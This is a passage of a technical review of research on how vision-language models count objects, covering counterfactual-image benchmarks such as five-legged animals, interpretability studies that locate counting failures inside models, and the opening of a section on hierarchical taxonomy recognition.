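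These results also show how quickly the models have improved. In early 2026, the best score on BabyVision was Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 49.7%, and adults scored 94.1%. By August, a model with 27 billion parameters had reached 65.7% without code. The 20.5% from early 2026 is therefore out of date as a measure of current models, but there seems to be no published score to replace it. Qwen did not publish separate results for counting blocks, and a score of 85.6% leaves about 56 wrong answers, so in principle the model could have failed all of the block questions.

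The strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, also seem to have no published scores on any of these counting tests. The most recent comparison is *Qwen3.8-Max for Vision* (2026), by Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools. Qwen3.8-Max tied with Gemini 3.6 Flash for first place in counting, but Roboflow did not publish the scores. It did publish an example of an error, in which Qwen3.8-Max counted 10 metal brackets in a bin that held 12. Roboflow says such errors are common when objects overlap, look alike or reflect light.

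### When to use a separate counter

A detector is usually the better choice for counting the same familiar objects in many pictures, if the objects are far enough apart to box. It takes a fraction of a second, and its boxes show what it counted. In the GroundCount experiment, the detector was almost as accurate as the best VLM and about a hundred times faster.

A VLM is more useful when the question adds a condition. In one of Roboflow's tests, the model had to count only the defective candies, which it could recognise by comparing sizes. Owusu and Sheshappanavar point out in *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) that one traffic scene can have different correct counts for "vehicles", "parked cars" and "moving cars". A detector whose only category is "car" can't produce the last two counts. A VLM can interpret the question and use a detector's list of objects as evidence.

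Dense crowds need a third kind of counter, because the people overlap too much for separate boxes. A density model predicts how much of an object lies in each small area of the image and adds up the results:

$$\hat{c}=\sum_{x}\sum_{y}D(x,y)$$

Here $D(x,y)$ is the predicted density at position $(x,y)$ and $\hat{c}$ is the estimated count. If four neighbouring areas have densities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, the model counts two people without identifying the boundary between them.

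The early density models could count only the kind of object they were trained on, so a crowd counter could not count cells under a microscope. Newer counters accept a few example crops or a text description of the object to count. Owusu and Sheshappanavar warn that claims about how well these counters generalize rest largely on one dataset, FSC-147, and that the methods that score best on it still have trouble with similar-looking objects and unfamiliar kinds of image. Anyone choosing a counter should therefore test it on their own pictures, including the most crowded ones.

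## Dogs with five legs: counting against expectation

A counterfactual image shows a familiar thing altered in one respect, such as a dog with five legs. When asked how many legs such a dog has, the leading generative VLMs of early 2025 almost always answered "four". *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) documents this with a test called VLMBias and argues that the models rely on prior knowledge of the subject instead of counting what is in the picture.

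### How VLMBias works

For the animals, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini list 100 well-known species. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then drew each one from the side and added a leg. The researchers checked the results by hand and kept one clear image for each of 91 species, giving 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. Image generators are also strongly biased toward the usual count. When asked for an Audi with five rings, Gemini often drew four. A later study, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), accepted only 110 of 302 candidate images for counting, though it rejected some for being ambiguous or badly drawn.

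The researchers also used image editors to make the logos, and drew everything else with code. Each image comes in three sizes, making 1,392 in all.

The questions avoid naming the subject. Those about animals are "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal", and those about Nike's swooshes use the phrase "stylized curves". The bias rate is the share of responses that give the expected but wrong answer, such as "four" for the five-legged dog. The table gives averages for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

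| | Alteration | Accuracy (%) | Bias rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | one extra leg | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Car and shoe logos | different number of rings, stripes or other parts | 6.13 | 92.99 |
| Flags | one star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | one piece missing or replaced | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Game boards | one row or column more or fewer | 2.26 | 93.45 |
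| Optical illusions | in half the images, a change that reverses the answer | 50.87 | 49.05 |
| Patterned grids | one cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44 | 43.45 |
| Average | | 17.05 | 75.70 |

Accuracy was 1.01% on the three-legged birds and 2.50% on the five-legged mammals, and about nine-tenths of the correct answers came from GPT-4.1. The illusions inflate the overall average because their questions are yes-or-no and half of the images are unaltered, so a model that always gives the textbook answer scores 50%. Without the illusions, average accuracy is 11.4% and the bias rate is 80.1%.

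On 66 unaltered images, all five models identified every subject and answered every question about it correctly, so they had learned what is normal for each subject. But this sanity test doesn't show that they could count the parts, because "four" is right for an ordinary dog even if the model doesn't detect its legs.

### What prompts the expected answer

Removing the background had the largest effect, raising accuracy by 21.09 points to 38.14% and lowering the bias rate to 35.12%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the surroundings lead the models to give the usual number. But the share of answers that were neither right nor expected also rose, from 7% to 27%, so many of the biased answers were replaced by ordinary miscounts. For the animals, the researchers seem to have cropped the picture to the legs, which may also have made the legs larger.

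Adding the subject's name lowered accuracy instead. With "Adidas" written above a four-striped shoe, and similar labels on the other images, average accuracy fell by 4.49 points. Putting the name in the question lowered it by 4.75 points for the two models tested, with chess pieces accounting for just over half of that loss. A name doesn't make a stripe or a chess piece harder to see, so these drops suggest that expectation affects the answer.

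The yes-or-no questions don't require the models to produce a number. On questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models were always right about the originals but only 25.11% right about the altered images. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since a model that always said "yes" would score 100% and 0%. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) left such questions out of a similar test because VLMs tend to answer "yes". In VLMBias, models shown an original animal beside its altered version said that the two had different numbers of legs only 11.76% of the time, which the same tendency could also explain.

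The patterned grids test whether the expectation has to come from memory. Each grid has between 6 and 12 cells per side, and the number of dots or tally marks in a cell rises from one at the edge to a maximum in the centre. One cell breaks the pattern. The researchers invented these grids, so no model could have memorised them, yet 43.45% of answers gave the number that would have fit the pattern. A pattern within the picture can apparently mislead a model much as a remembered fact can. But some of these errors may come from simply misreading a neighbouring cell, which often contains the expected number.

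Telling the models to rely on what was visible raised accuracy by only 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by only 2.70. Examples helped GPT-4.1 much more. Its accuracy on animals rose from 9.52% to 25.27% when the prompt included one normal and one altered animal with their leg counts, and to 60.81% with firmer labels and a hint that the next animal was unusual. With the same hint and examples, o4-mini reached only 8.30%, and its responses sometimes contradicted the labels.

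### Reasoning, tools and pointing

For o3, o4-mini and the newer Grok 4, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of about 40%, then fell. Vo and colleagues call the decline overthinking. But they didn't control how long the models reasoned, and models may reason longest on the questions that are hardest for them, so the decline doesn't prove that extra reasoning lowers accuracy. Alzahrani and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off for the same images. Reasoning raised the average accuracy of four open models by 3.8 points.

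Vo and colleagues also tested o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could run code to crop and enlarge the image. It scored 25.08%, against 23.18% without tools, but used the tools on only 29.66% of the questions. It scored 51.59% on those questions, though tool use was up to the model, so they may have been easier. On the animal images, it was right only 8.33% of the time even when it used tools.

Models trained to point at objects did far better on animals. Moondream-2B, which counts by listing the coordinates of each object, scored 74.36%. Molmo-72B scored 90.11% when it pointed and 48.90% overall. The Molmo models choose when to point, so this gap may not be due to pointing itself, but changing the question's wording offers a test. Across all subjects, starting the question with "Count" instead of "How many" raised the two Molmo models' rate of pointing from 39% to 63% and their accuracy from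 29.5% to 45.3%. The same change raised the original five models' accuracy by only 1.2 points, so pointing probably caused much of Molmo's improvement. Pointing isn't a general solution, since Moondream got none of the patterned grids right.

### Prior knowledge or poor resolution?

A model that gives a wrong answer about an altered image may still have used the image. It might fail to detect the dog's fifth leg and answer "four". Because VLMBias adds only one leg to each animal, missing that leg produces the expected answer, so the bias rate doesn't distinguish this mistake from an answer given from memory.

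Small parts seem to cause difficulty. Accuracy was 0.44% on car logos, which take up little of the photograph, and 17.57% on the larger shoe logos. Increasing the image size from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised overall accuracy only from 15.43% to 18.28%, but resizing can't add detail that the original lacks.

The two causes can also work together. By Bayes' rule, the odds of five legs against four, given the image, are

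$$\frac{P(5\mid \text{image})}{P(4\mid \text{image})}=\frac{P(5)}{P(4)}\times\frac{P(\text{image}\mid 5)}{P(\text{image}\mid 4)}$$

Prior knowledge matters most when the visual evidence is weak. Suppose four-legged dogs are 1,000 times as common as five-legged ones (an invented figure). If a blurry image favours five legs by 50 to 1, the odds are still 20 to 1 for four. If a sharp image favours five by 100,000 to 1, the odds become 100 to 1 for five. The general point holds even if a model doesn't calculate this way.

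People also fall back on expectation when they get only a glimpse. When Vo and colleagues showed people the altered animals for 0.2 seconds, 50.00% of the answers were right and 34.44% gave the expected number. After two seconds, 93.75% were right, so the extra legs are easy enough to see.

CounterCount separates the two explanations better because its alterations vary more. Alzahrani and colleagues made 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images, covering 379 subjects from spiders to the Starbucks logo. One altered image shows a giraffe with five heads. A model that overlooked one head would answer "four", while a model that relied on expectation would answer "one". On questions with four options, 16 models averaged 91.6% accuracy for the ordinary images and 49.5% for the altered ones. Of their errors on altered images, 77% matched the expected number, whereas random choice among the three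 wrong options would give 33%.

Images with missing parts provide the best evidence that the models rely on prior knowledge when they count. If a cat has three legs, a model that overlooks parts should answer "three" or fewer. Yet the models gave the usual number 64–67% of the time when the image had too few parts, compared with 22–36% when it had too many. A model might assume that the cat's fourth leg is hidden behind another, but that assumption also comes from knowing that cats have four legs.

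In another experiment, CounterCount blurred everything except the counted parts, which made the subject harder to recognise. Accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points. This isolates the effect of recognition better than VLMBias's background removal, which also enlarged the parts. The gain was smaller than in VLMBias, which may mean that cropping helped there mainly by magnifying the legs, or that models could still recognise the subject from the sharp parts in CounterCount.

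In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models crops and enlarged views of the altered parts. For counting, even the enlarged views, the more helpful of the two, lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points, which suggests that resolution is not the main problem. The prompts reminded the models of what is usual before asking the question, so expectation may have had more influence than it would in normal use. Enlarged views raised Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy across the five subject areas, one of which was counting, by 11.8 points, so some models can use the extra detail.

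Vo and colleagues offer more direct evidence that the image features encode the extra leg. A probe they trained on the image encoder of LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95.26% of the time, while the full model scored 49.71% and almost always answered "four". However, the five-legged pictures had apparently been edited an extra time, and the probe may have detected traces of that editing instead of the leg. The model also scored only 65.52% at telling four plain rectangles from five, which come in no usual number, so it was also simply poor at counting.

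The human score on CounterCount's altered images, 97.5%, exaggerates the gap with the models. It comes from majority votes of 25 people, all of whom had passed a trial in which six of the ten images were altered, so they had good reason to expect unusual counts. The models had no such warning. When the researchers told them that some images were altered, the models' average accuracy rose only from 49.5% to 53.8%, so the missing warning explains little of the gap.

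### Later models

Vo and colleagues later tested two models from later in 2025 on VLMBias. Grok 4 scored 17.71%, no better than the older models, while GPT-5 scored 30.72%. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from chess pieces, where it scored 84.72%. It scored only 4.76% on the animals.

CounterCount tested models from 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Two open models did better on the altered images: Gemma 4 31B scored 64.6% and Qwen3.8-27B scored 62.1%. GPT-5.6 Luna also scored below the best open models. These figures may understate what the models can do in normal use, because Alzahrani and colleagues switched off reasoning for the main test.

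The evidence on model size is mixed, and size alone hasn't removed the problem. In CounterCount, larger models did better in every model family except Gemma 3, whose accuracy fell with size. In VLMBias, the larger versions of two older open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, had higher bias rates than the smaller ones.

The best recent result is on *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026), a broad counting test that includes 163 questions about altered objects such as a one-clawed lobster. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.6% on these questions and Gemini 3 Flash 69.9%, the two highest scores among more than 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 35.0%. Google's image generator made the pictures, which could conceivably favour Gemini. On VLMBias, though, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0% on animals drawn by an older Gemini model.

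The study also asked about objects that were missing from the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on these questions than any other model, correctly answering "zero" only 55.2% of the time. The much older Qwen2.5-VL 7B did so 95.6% of the time, but it scored only 20.9% on altered objects.

*Testing Gemini 3 Pro* (Batra, 2025) reports a perfect score for that model on four altered objects, but the test was small and informal and used homemade drawings. One, a six-legged cat, is an ellipse on six evenly spaced lines, with "Count carefully!" written underneath. Such a crude drawing may not resemble a real cat closely enough to test the effect of expectation, and Batra reports no results on VLMBias images. The strongest models of late 2026 seem to have no published scores on VLMBias, CounterCount or HoloCount.

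## Where the count is lost inside the model

A generative VLM can lose a count in several places. The image encoder may not represent the objects separately, the language model may fail to add them up, or it may reach the right total and still write the wrong number. The probe on LLaVA-OneVision suggested that an encoder can register a fifth leg that the full model leaves out of its answer. Other groups have used probes and interventions to locate where counting fails, but they disagree.

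### The Go-board experiment

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small VLM from scratch so that they could control which numbers it learned from. Its images show Go boards with 19 × 19 positions, and it has to count the black stones. The boards also contain white stones, so the total number of stones doesn't give away the answer. Each stone fills exactly one image patch. Training had two stages:

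1. The language model learned to count a given letter in strings of 361 characters, with up to 99 occurrences.
2. The full model learned to count stones on boards with up to 49 black ones, while still practising on letters up to 99.

The model could therefore write "75" and count 75 letters, but it had never been trained on a board with 75 black stones. It counted letters perfectly up to 99 and stones perfectly up to 49, but its accuracy was 0% from 50 stones on. Letter counting failed in the same way from 100, so the model had not learned a general rule for counting letters either.

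To check whether the encoder still registered the stones, the researchers trained a probe that looks at the vector for one board position and decides whether it holds a black stone. The "hidden number" is the sum of its decisions:

$$N_H=\sum_{i=1}^{361} f(z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the encoder's vector for position $i$, and $f(z_i)$ is 1 if the probe detects a black stone and 0 otherwise. Suppose a board has 75 black stones, the probe detects all of them and the model answers 49. The error on the vision side is |75 − 75| = 0, and the error on the language side is |75 − 49| = 26. The researchers trained the probe only on boards with up to 49 black stones, but its count matched the true count up to 120.

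This shows that the encoder represents the stones separately on crowded boards, but not that the model ever computes "75", because the addition happens outside the model. The probe's success on fuller boards is unsurprising, since a position with a black stone looks the same whether the board holds 30 stones or 120.

In the masking test, the researchers stopped the model from attending to the vectors of $k$ black stones. If the model counts from these vectors, its answer should drop by exactly $k$. It did almost every time when they hid up to three stones, and about three-quarters of the time when they hid five. So the answer depends on the vectors that the probe reads. But the test used only boards with up to 49 stones, where the model counts correctly, so it can't explain why the model fails on larger numbers.

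A comparison task gives better evidence that the model retains some information about quantity beyond 49 stones. The model received a board and a string of letters and had to say whether the number of black stones matched the number of times a given letter appeared. After training on boards with up to 49 stones, it was more than 70% accurate on boards with 50 to 99, where guessing gives 50%. The task requires the model itself to use the quantity, but it may not need the exact count, since a rough estimate is enough when the two numbers are far apart.

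### Two number systems or a missing digit?

Pang and colleagues conclude that the model has separate number systems for images and text, with no link between "75 stones" and the word "75" unless training supplies one. As evidence, they found the smallest set of attention heads (the components that move information between positions) that each task needs. The sets for counting stones and counting letters shared no heads in 73.58% of cases. But the language model has only four heads, so if each task needed one head, chosen at random, the two would differ 75% of the time.

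A simpler explanation may be that the model stopped some answers after the first digit. Beyond 49, it mostly answered "49", "5" or "6", or wrote nothing. It writes numbers one digit at a time, and in its training on boards, an answer that began with 5 or 6 always ended there. Some of the "5" and "6" answers may therefore be the first digits of numbers in the fifties and sixties. If so, the quantity reached the output, and the model failed only to write the second digit. The researchers treat these answers as memorised small numbers and did not test this possibility.

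They also conclude that more data alone won't solve the problem. The experiment can't show this, because the model never trained on boards with 50 to 99 stones.

### The check on Qwen3-VL

The researchers repeated the test on Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model released in 2025, using 6 × 6 boards with 0 to 20 black stones. The accuracy of the model's answers fell quickly above five stones and was close to zero by 15, even though the prompt asked it to do a compact check, such as counting each row, before answering. The model was much better at counting letters in text. The count read from the model's internal activations was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. Probes on the language model's first 40 layers were more than 99% accurate, and probe accuracy declined slightly over the last 20 or so.

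The symptoms resemble those of the small model, but the cause may differ. Qwen3-VL was presumably trained on many pictures with 6 to 20 objects, so a complete lack of examples can't explain its errors.

### Separate probes for the true and the stated count

The hidden number comes from adding up separate detections. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, looked for the total itself at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers. They tested two InternVL2 and two Qwen3-VL models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on drawings of one to nine shapes and on CountBench images with up to nine objects. At each layer they trained three probes to predict the true count, the number the model would state, and whether that number would be wrong, respectively.

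Most types of probe scored above 80% for both the true count and the stated count, and the scores were nearly perfect for Qwen3-VL-8B. The true count became readable in earlier layers than the stated one. For InternVL2-1B, probes for the stated count scored only 60–65%, but the error probes scored above 90%.

The researchers then measured how far the first two probes rely on the same directions in the model's activations:

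$$\text{alignment}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\theta_i$$

Each $\theta_i$ is the angle between a best-matching pair of directions, one from each probe's $k$ main directions. If an activation were (7, 5), reading along the first axis would give 7 and reading along the second would give 5, so the activation could contain the right number while the model stated the wrong one. For the more flexible probes, the measured directions were close to perpendicular.

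That result is hard to interpret without a baseline. A large network may encode the same count along many directions, so two probes could use different ones even if trained to predict the same thing. On two of the four sets of drawings, Qwen3-VL-8B answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, so its two probes learned from nearly identical labels. The angle between two probes that were both trained to predict the true count would show how much of the reported angle is unrelated to errors, but the paper doesn't report this baseline.

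Steering tests whether these directions affect the answer. El-Shangiti and colleagues changed the activation $x$ at one layer of InternVL2-1B to

$$x'=x+\alpha\,\mathrm{rms}(x)\,\frac{w_{\text{true}}-w_{\text{stated}}}{\|w_{\text{true}}-w_{\text{stated}}\|}$$

where $w_{\text{true}}$ and $w_{\text{stated}}$ are the true-count probe's weights for the right number and for the number the model had stated. The factor $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ matches the push to the typical size of the activation's components, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. On drawings with mixed colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%. Pushes in random directions did not help, and pushing too hard in the probe's direction did harm.

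The directions therefore influence the answer. But the researchers needed the true count to choose each direction, so this kind of steering can't correct a model in normal use. It also doesn't show that the model already had the right count, since steering towards "seven" could make it answer "seven" either way.

### Asking again when a probe predicts an error

Once trained, error probes can be used without knowing the true count. When a probe predicted a mistake, the researchers repeated the question, gave the model its previous answer and told it that answer was definitely wrong. The table compares this with asking again about every image and about the same number of randomly chosen images.

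| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Ask again every time | Ask again at random | Ask again when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B, mixed shapes | 26.5 | 23.5 | 24.0 | 31.8 |
| InternVL2-4B, mixed shapes | 34.6 | 50.9 | 45.7 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, mixed shapes | 71.5 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, mixed shapes | 79.3 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, CountBench | 79.9 | 89.0 | 81.1 | 88.6 |

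The largest gain was 15.6 points, for InternVL2-4B, and the average was 5.3. For that model, asking again every time did slightly better than relying on the probe, so the probe mainly saved computation. The probe mattered more for InternVL2-1B, which often abandoned right answers when told they were wrong.

The gains don't always require a hidden count. Telling a model its answer is wrong leaves eight possible numbers, so a random guess would correct 12.5% of the errors. On the drawings, InternVL2-1B corrected between 8% and 17%, about what guessing would achieve. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected between 25% and 61%, so it must have been using more information.

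The probes may also detect crowded images instead of errors. El-Shangiti and colleagues suspect that their probes on the image encoder do this, because the models make more mistakes when there are more objects. The probes on the language layers could benefit from the same shortcut.

### The output layer

Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, place the main fault in the output layer, which turns the language model's final activation into a score for each possible next word. They tested five generative VLMs on counting one to nine coloured shapes. For LLaVA-OneVision, a linear probe read the count from the final activation with nearly perfect accuracy, but the output layer's answers were about 30 points less accurate. The other models showed a similar pattern.

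Retraining only the output layer raised average accuracy on the drawings from 61.0% to 78.1%. For photographs, retraining it on other photographs raised accuracy by 4.5 points to 62.2%. If the output layer were the only problem, accuracy on the drawings should have come closer to the probe's, although the comparison is not quite fair because the retrained models had to count new combinations of colour and shape. The retrained models were also still less accurate for some numbers than for others, and the researchers conclude that these biases lie deeper in the network.

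### The language layers

Le, Irawan and Vo (2026), in *Counting to Four is still a Chore for VLMs*, found a loss earlier in the model. They attached small detectors to different parts of frozen VLMs and measured how well each could draw boxes around simple shapes. The score is average precision, which is 1 when the detector finds every object without false alarms. In Qwen2.5-VL it fell from 0.554 at the projector, just before the language model, to 0.282 inside the language model, and in Qwen3-VL it fell from 0.705 to 0.372.

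This measures where the objects are. A model that has already computed the count can discard their locations, so the drop doesn't prove that the count is lost.

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, traced how the count moves through Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They made pairs of pictures with different numbers of dots and copied activations from one run into the other, as Quantmeyer and colleagues did with negated captions. Before layer 15, copying the activations at the image positions changed the answer. From layer 15, the effect of copying them dropped sharply, while the effect of copying those at the last position in the prompt rose to a peak at layer 23. The right number became the model's top choice only in the last two of its 28 layers.

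This handover could explain why the locations fade, since the necessary information has already been passed on. However, when Che and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, pictures with one to four dots formed separate groups, while those with more dots overlapped. The overlap might come partly from reducing thousands of dimensions to two.

To fix this, they fine-tuned the model on 8,000 pictures of dots and polygons, adding a loss that directs attention to the objects and sharpening the focus of the heads that matter for counting. Accuracy on PixMo's photographs rose from 58.8% to 64.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 61.7%, so about half the gain didn't depend on knowing which parts of the network do the counting.

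### The image encoder

Chapus and colleagues place the failure even earlier, arguing that generative VLMs inherit it from encoders such as CLIP's, which image-text training leaves weak at counting. *CountQA* (2025) adds that the projector may discard the spatial detail needed to separate objects in a dense group. Both claims are explanations for poor scores rather than measurements of what the encoder's output contains.

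*ResVision* (December 2026) found that the encoder of Qwen3.8, a recent open model, blurred patterns that repeat more often than about every 42 pixels. The encoder produces one vector, or token, for every 32 × 32 pixels. The paper uses an altered shoe from VLMBias to show how this blurring can affect an answer. At the original size, the shoe's four stripes covered two tokens, and the model counted three. When the researchers enlarged the photograph fourfold, the stripes covered eight tokens and the model counted four. Enlarging a photograph adds no information, so the original must have contained enough for a correct count.

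Models also have difficulty with objects that touch. In tests by Le, Irawan and Vo, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 56.3% on small, separate shapes and 73.3% on larger ones, but between 14.0% and 56.4% on tightly packed shapes. Closeness alone isn't the problem, because most of the models Alghisi and colleagues tested did better with clustered shapes than with scattered ones. Those shapes never overlapped, since each had its own cell in a grid.

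Another experiment in *ResVision* suggests that the language model loses the count. The images showed 6 to 20 small shapes in a strip ten tokens wide. A linear probe on the encoder's output gave the right count every time. The full model was at least 93% accurate with fewer than ten shapes, 26.7% accurate with ten, and always wrong with 12 or more. During step-by-step counting, the model's attention moved roughly one token per number. In a strip of 12 tokens with 18 shapes, it stopped at the tenth token before the count was complete.

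### Changing how much attention the image gets

Le, Irawan and Vo report that the language layers give only 10.7% of their attention to the image on average, which suggests that increasing this share might be an easy remedy. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) tried changing how attention is distributed without retraining, using pictures of up to 50 objects against patterned backgrounds.

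| Accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen3 8B | Kimi-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 17.5 | 30.7 | 21.8 |
| Image attention doubled in all layers | 17.7 | 6.0 | 18.2 |
| Image attention halved in all layers | 12.5 | 9.2 | 18.8 |
| Less in early layers, more in late ones | 17.2 | 33.7 | 19.7 |
| More in early layers, less in late ones | 18.2 | 34.3 | 20.8 |
| More for patches with objects, late layers only | 17.7 | 30.2 | 22.5 |

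The best change added less than four points for any model. Two opposite schedules each helped Qwen3 and hurt Kimi-VL, so the results give no sign that models generally need more attention to the image at a particular stage. Making Kimi-VL's early layers attend only to the image brought its answers closer to the right number, cutting average relative error from 52% to 17%, but the share that were exactly right fell from 21.8% to 20.5%.

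Training a model to attend to the image also gave mixed results. Le, Irawan and Vo added a penalty whenever the image's share of attention fell below 40%. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on drawn circles was 48.1% before any fine-tuning, 18.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 30.4% after fine-tuning with the penalty. On photographs, the penalty slightly lowered its accuracy.

A small share of attention may be enough if the model has already moved the relevant information to the text positions, as the tracing by Che and colleagues suggests.

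### Which findings conflict

The studies used different models, images and numbers, so some of the disagreements are only apparent.

| | Models examined inside | Images | Counts | Where counting fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | a small custom model, Qwen3-VL-32B | Go boards | 0–120 and 0–20 | linking quantity to a number word |
| El-Shangiti and colleagues | InternVL2, Qwen3-VL (1–8B) | drawn shapes, CountBench | 1–9 | reading out the count |
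| Alghisi and colleagues | five VLMs (7–10B) | drawn shapes | 1–9 | output layer |
| Le, Irawan and Vo | several open VLMs | drawn shapes | 3–12 | language layers |
| Che and colleagues | mainly Qwen2.5-VL-7B | dots | 1–10 | overlapping activations for larger counts |
| *ResVision* | Qwen3.8 | small shapes in a strip | 6–20 | objects that share tokens |

The first three accounts are compatible because they all place the failure late, after the model has a usable quantity but before it writes the number. The fading of locations doesn't necessarily contradict the Qwen3-VL-32B result, where stones stayed readable through 40 layers, because the tasks differed. The Qwen3-VL-32B probe only classified whether a known position held a stone, while the object detectors had to find shapes of various sizes and draw boxes around them.

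Findings conflict for larger numbers. If the activations for six, seven and eight objects overlap by the final layer, retraining the output layer can't fully separate them. But if a linear probe can separate them almost perfectly, any overlap is too small to matter for counting. Retraining the output layer has only partly worked, which could be because the original layer read the count poorly, because the count was already imprecise before it reached that layer, or both.

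Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation either, because every stone on the Go boards had its own token and Qwen3-VL-32B still failed well before the board was full. Qwen3.8 is newer and had to count along a strip instead of across a grid, so the two models may fail for different reasons.

### What a probe can prove

A probe trained on labelled examples can extract a count that the model no longer uses, and can miss information that the model does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports both cases in a vision transformer trained to count up to ten blocks. In the last layers, probes on the blocks' patches read the total with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from another picture left the model's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, yet replacing a single block's activation could change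 the answer from one to two.

Simple pictures make the problem worse. Che and colleagues point out that a linear probe can count the objects in such pictures with over 99% accuracy before the language model has processed anything. In the single-shape drawings of El-Shangiti and colleagues, all objects are the same size, so the coloured area alone gives the count. A probe's score is more informative if the same probe fails on the raw pixels.

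Interventions such as masking, steering and swapping activations can show that a part of the network affects the answer. Most of those described here either began with correct counts or, like steering, used the true answer, so they are better evidence of how counting works than of why it fails.

Simple drawings can be harder for a model to count than realistic pictures. Qwen3-VL 8B counted one to ten black dots correctly 73.2% of the time, but scored 88.8% on realistic generated pictures of objects. This may be partly because such drawings were rare in its training data. Photographs add difficulties that Go boards lack, such as hidden objects and uncertainty about what belongs to the category. Prior knowledge of the subject, which misled models about five-legged dogs, also has little effect when the objects are plain shapes.

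Alghisi and colleagues kept counts to nine or below because some models write "42" as one token and others as two, which would make their scores hard to compare. Their results therefore can't show whether models make mistakes when they combine two digits, as the Go-board model may have done.

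## Right species, wrong family: recognition across a taxonomy

A photograph of an anemone fish also shows a spiny-finned fish, a fish, a vertebrate and an animal. In hierarchical recognition, a model must give an image's whole path, from the broadest class to the narrowest. Generative VLMs often choose the right species but the wrong family or order, and general-purpose dual encoders usually do worse.

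### Scoring a whole path

Leaf accuracy counts only the narrowest level, usually the species. Hierarchical consistent accuracy (HCA) counts an image only if the answer is right at every level:

$$\text{leaf}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat y_{i,L}=y_{i,L}]\qquad \text{HCA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{L}\mathbb{1}[\hat y_{i,j}=y_{i,j}]$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $L$ the number of levels, $\hat y_{i,j}$ the model's answer for image $i$ at level $j$, and $y_{i,j}$ the right answer. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't, so a single wrong answer makes the product 0. HCA therefore can never exceed leaf accuracy.

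For example, a model might label ten photographs at five levels each and get 8 of the 50 answers wrong, each on a different photograph, with two of the errors at the species level. Its average accuracy per level would be 84% and its leaf accuracy 80%, but only two photographs would be correct at every level, so its HCA would be 20%. If the eight errors fell on two photographs, four on each and including the species, the first two scores would stay the same and HCA would be 80%.

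Real results can look like the first case. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, tested Qwen2.5-VL 7B on photographs of plants labelled at six levels, from phylum to species. Its accuracy averaged 72.0% across the levels, but its leaf accuracy was 41.6% and its HCA 17.7%. The predicted path was correct down to class for 90.5% of the images, down to order for 65.3%, and down to genus for 35.2%.

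### The benchmark

Tan and colleagues made about a million four-choice questions from six taxonomies: plants and animals from iNaturalist-2021, birds from CUB-200, animals and artefacts from ImageNet, and food. All four options in a question come from the same level of the taxonomy. The table gives percentages for plants and birds. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and BioCLIP 2 is a dual encoder trained on biological taxonomy.

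| | Plants, species | Plants, whole path | Birds, species | Birds, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 28.1 | 0.2 | 80.4 | 4.3 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 95.3 | 37.9 | 92.9 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 41.6 | 17.7 | 65.5 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 55.0 | 32.8 | 75.0 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 42.6 | 19.2 | 67.6 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o | 63.0 | 35.5 | 87.3 | 82.0 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 0.02 | 25.0 | 0.4 |

The gap is narrower for birds, whose taxonomy has only four levels. GPT-4o was released in 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 seem to have no published scores on this benchmark.

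### Do the answer options exaggerate the gap?

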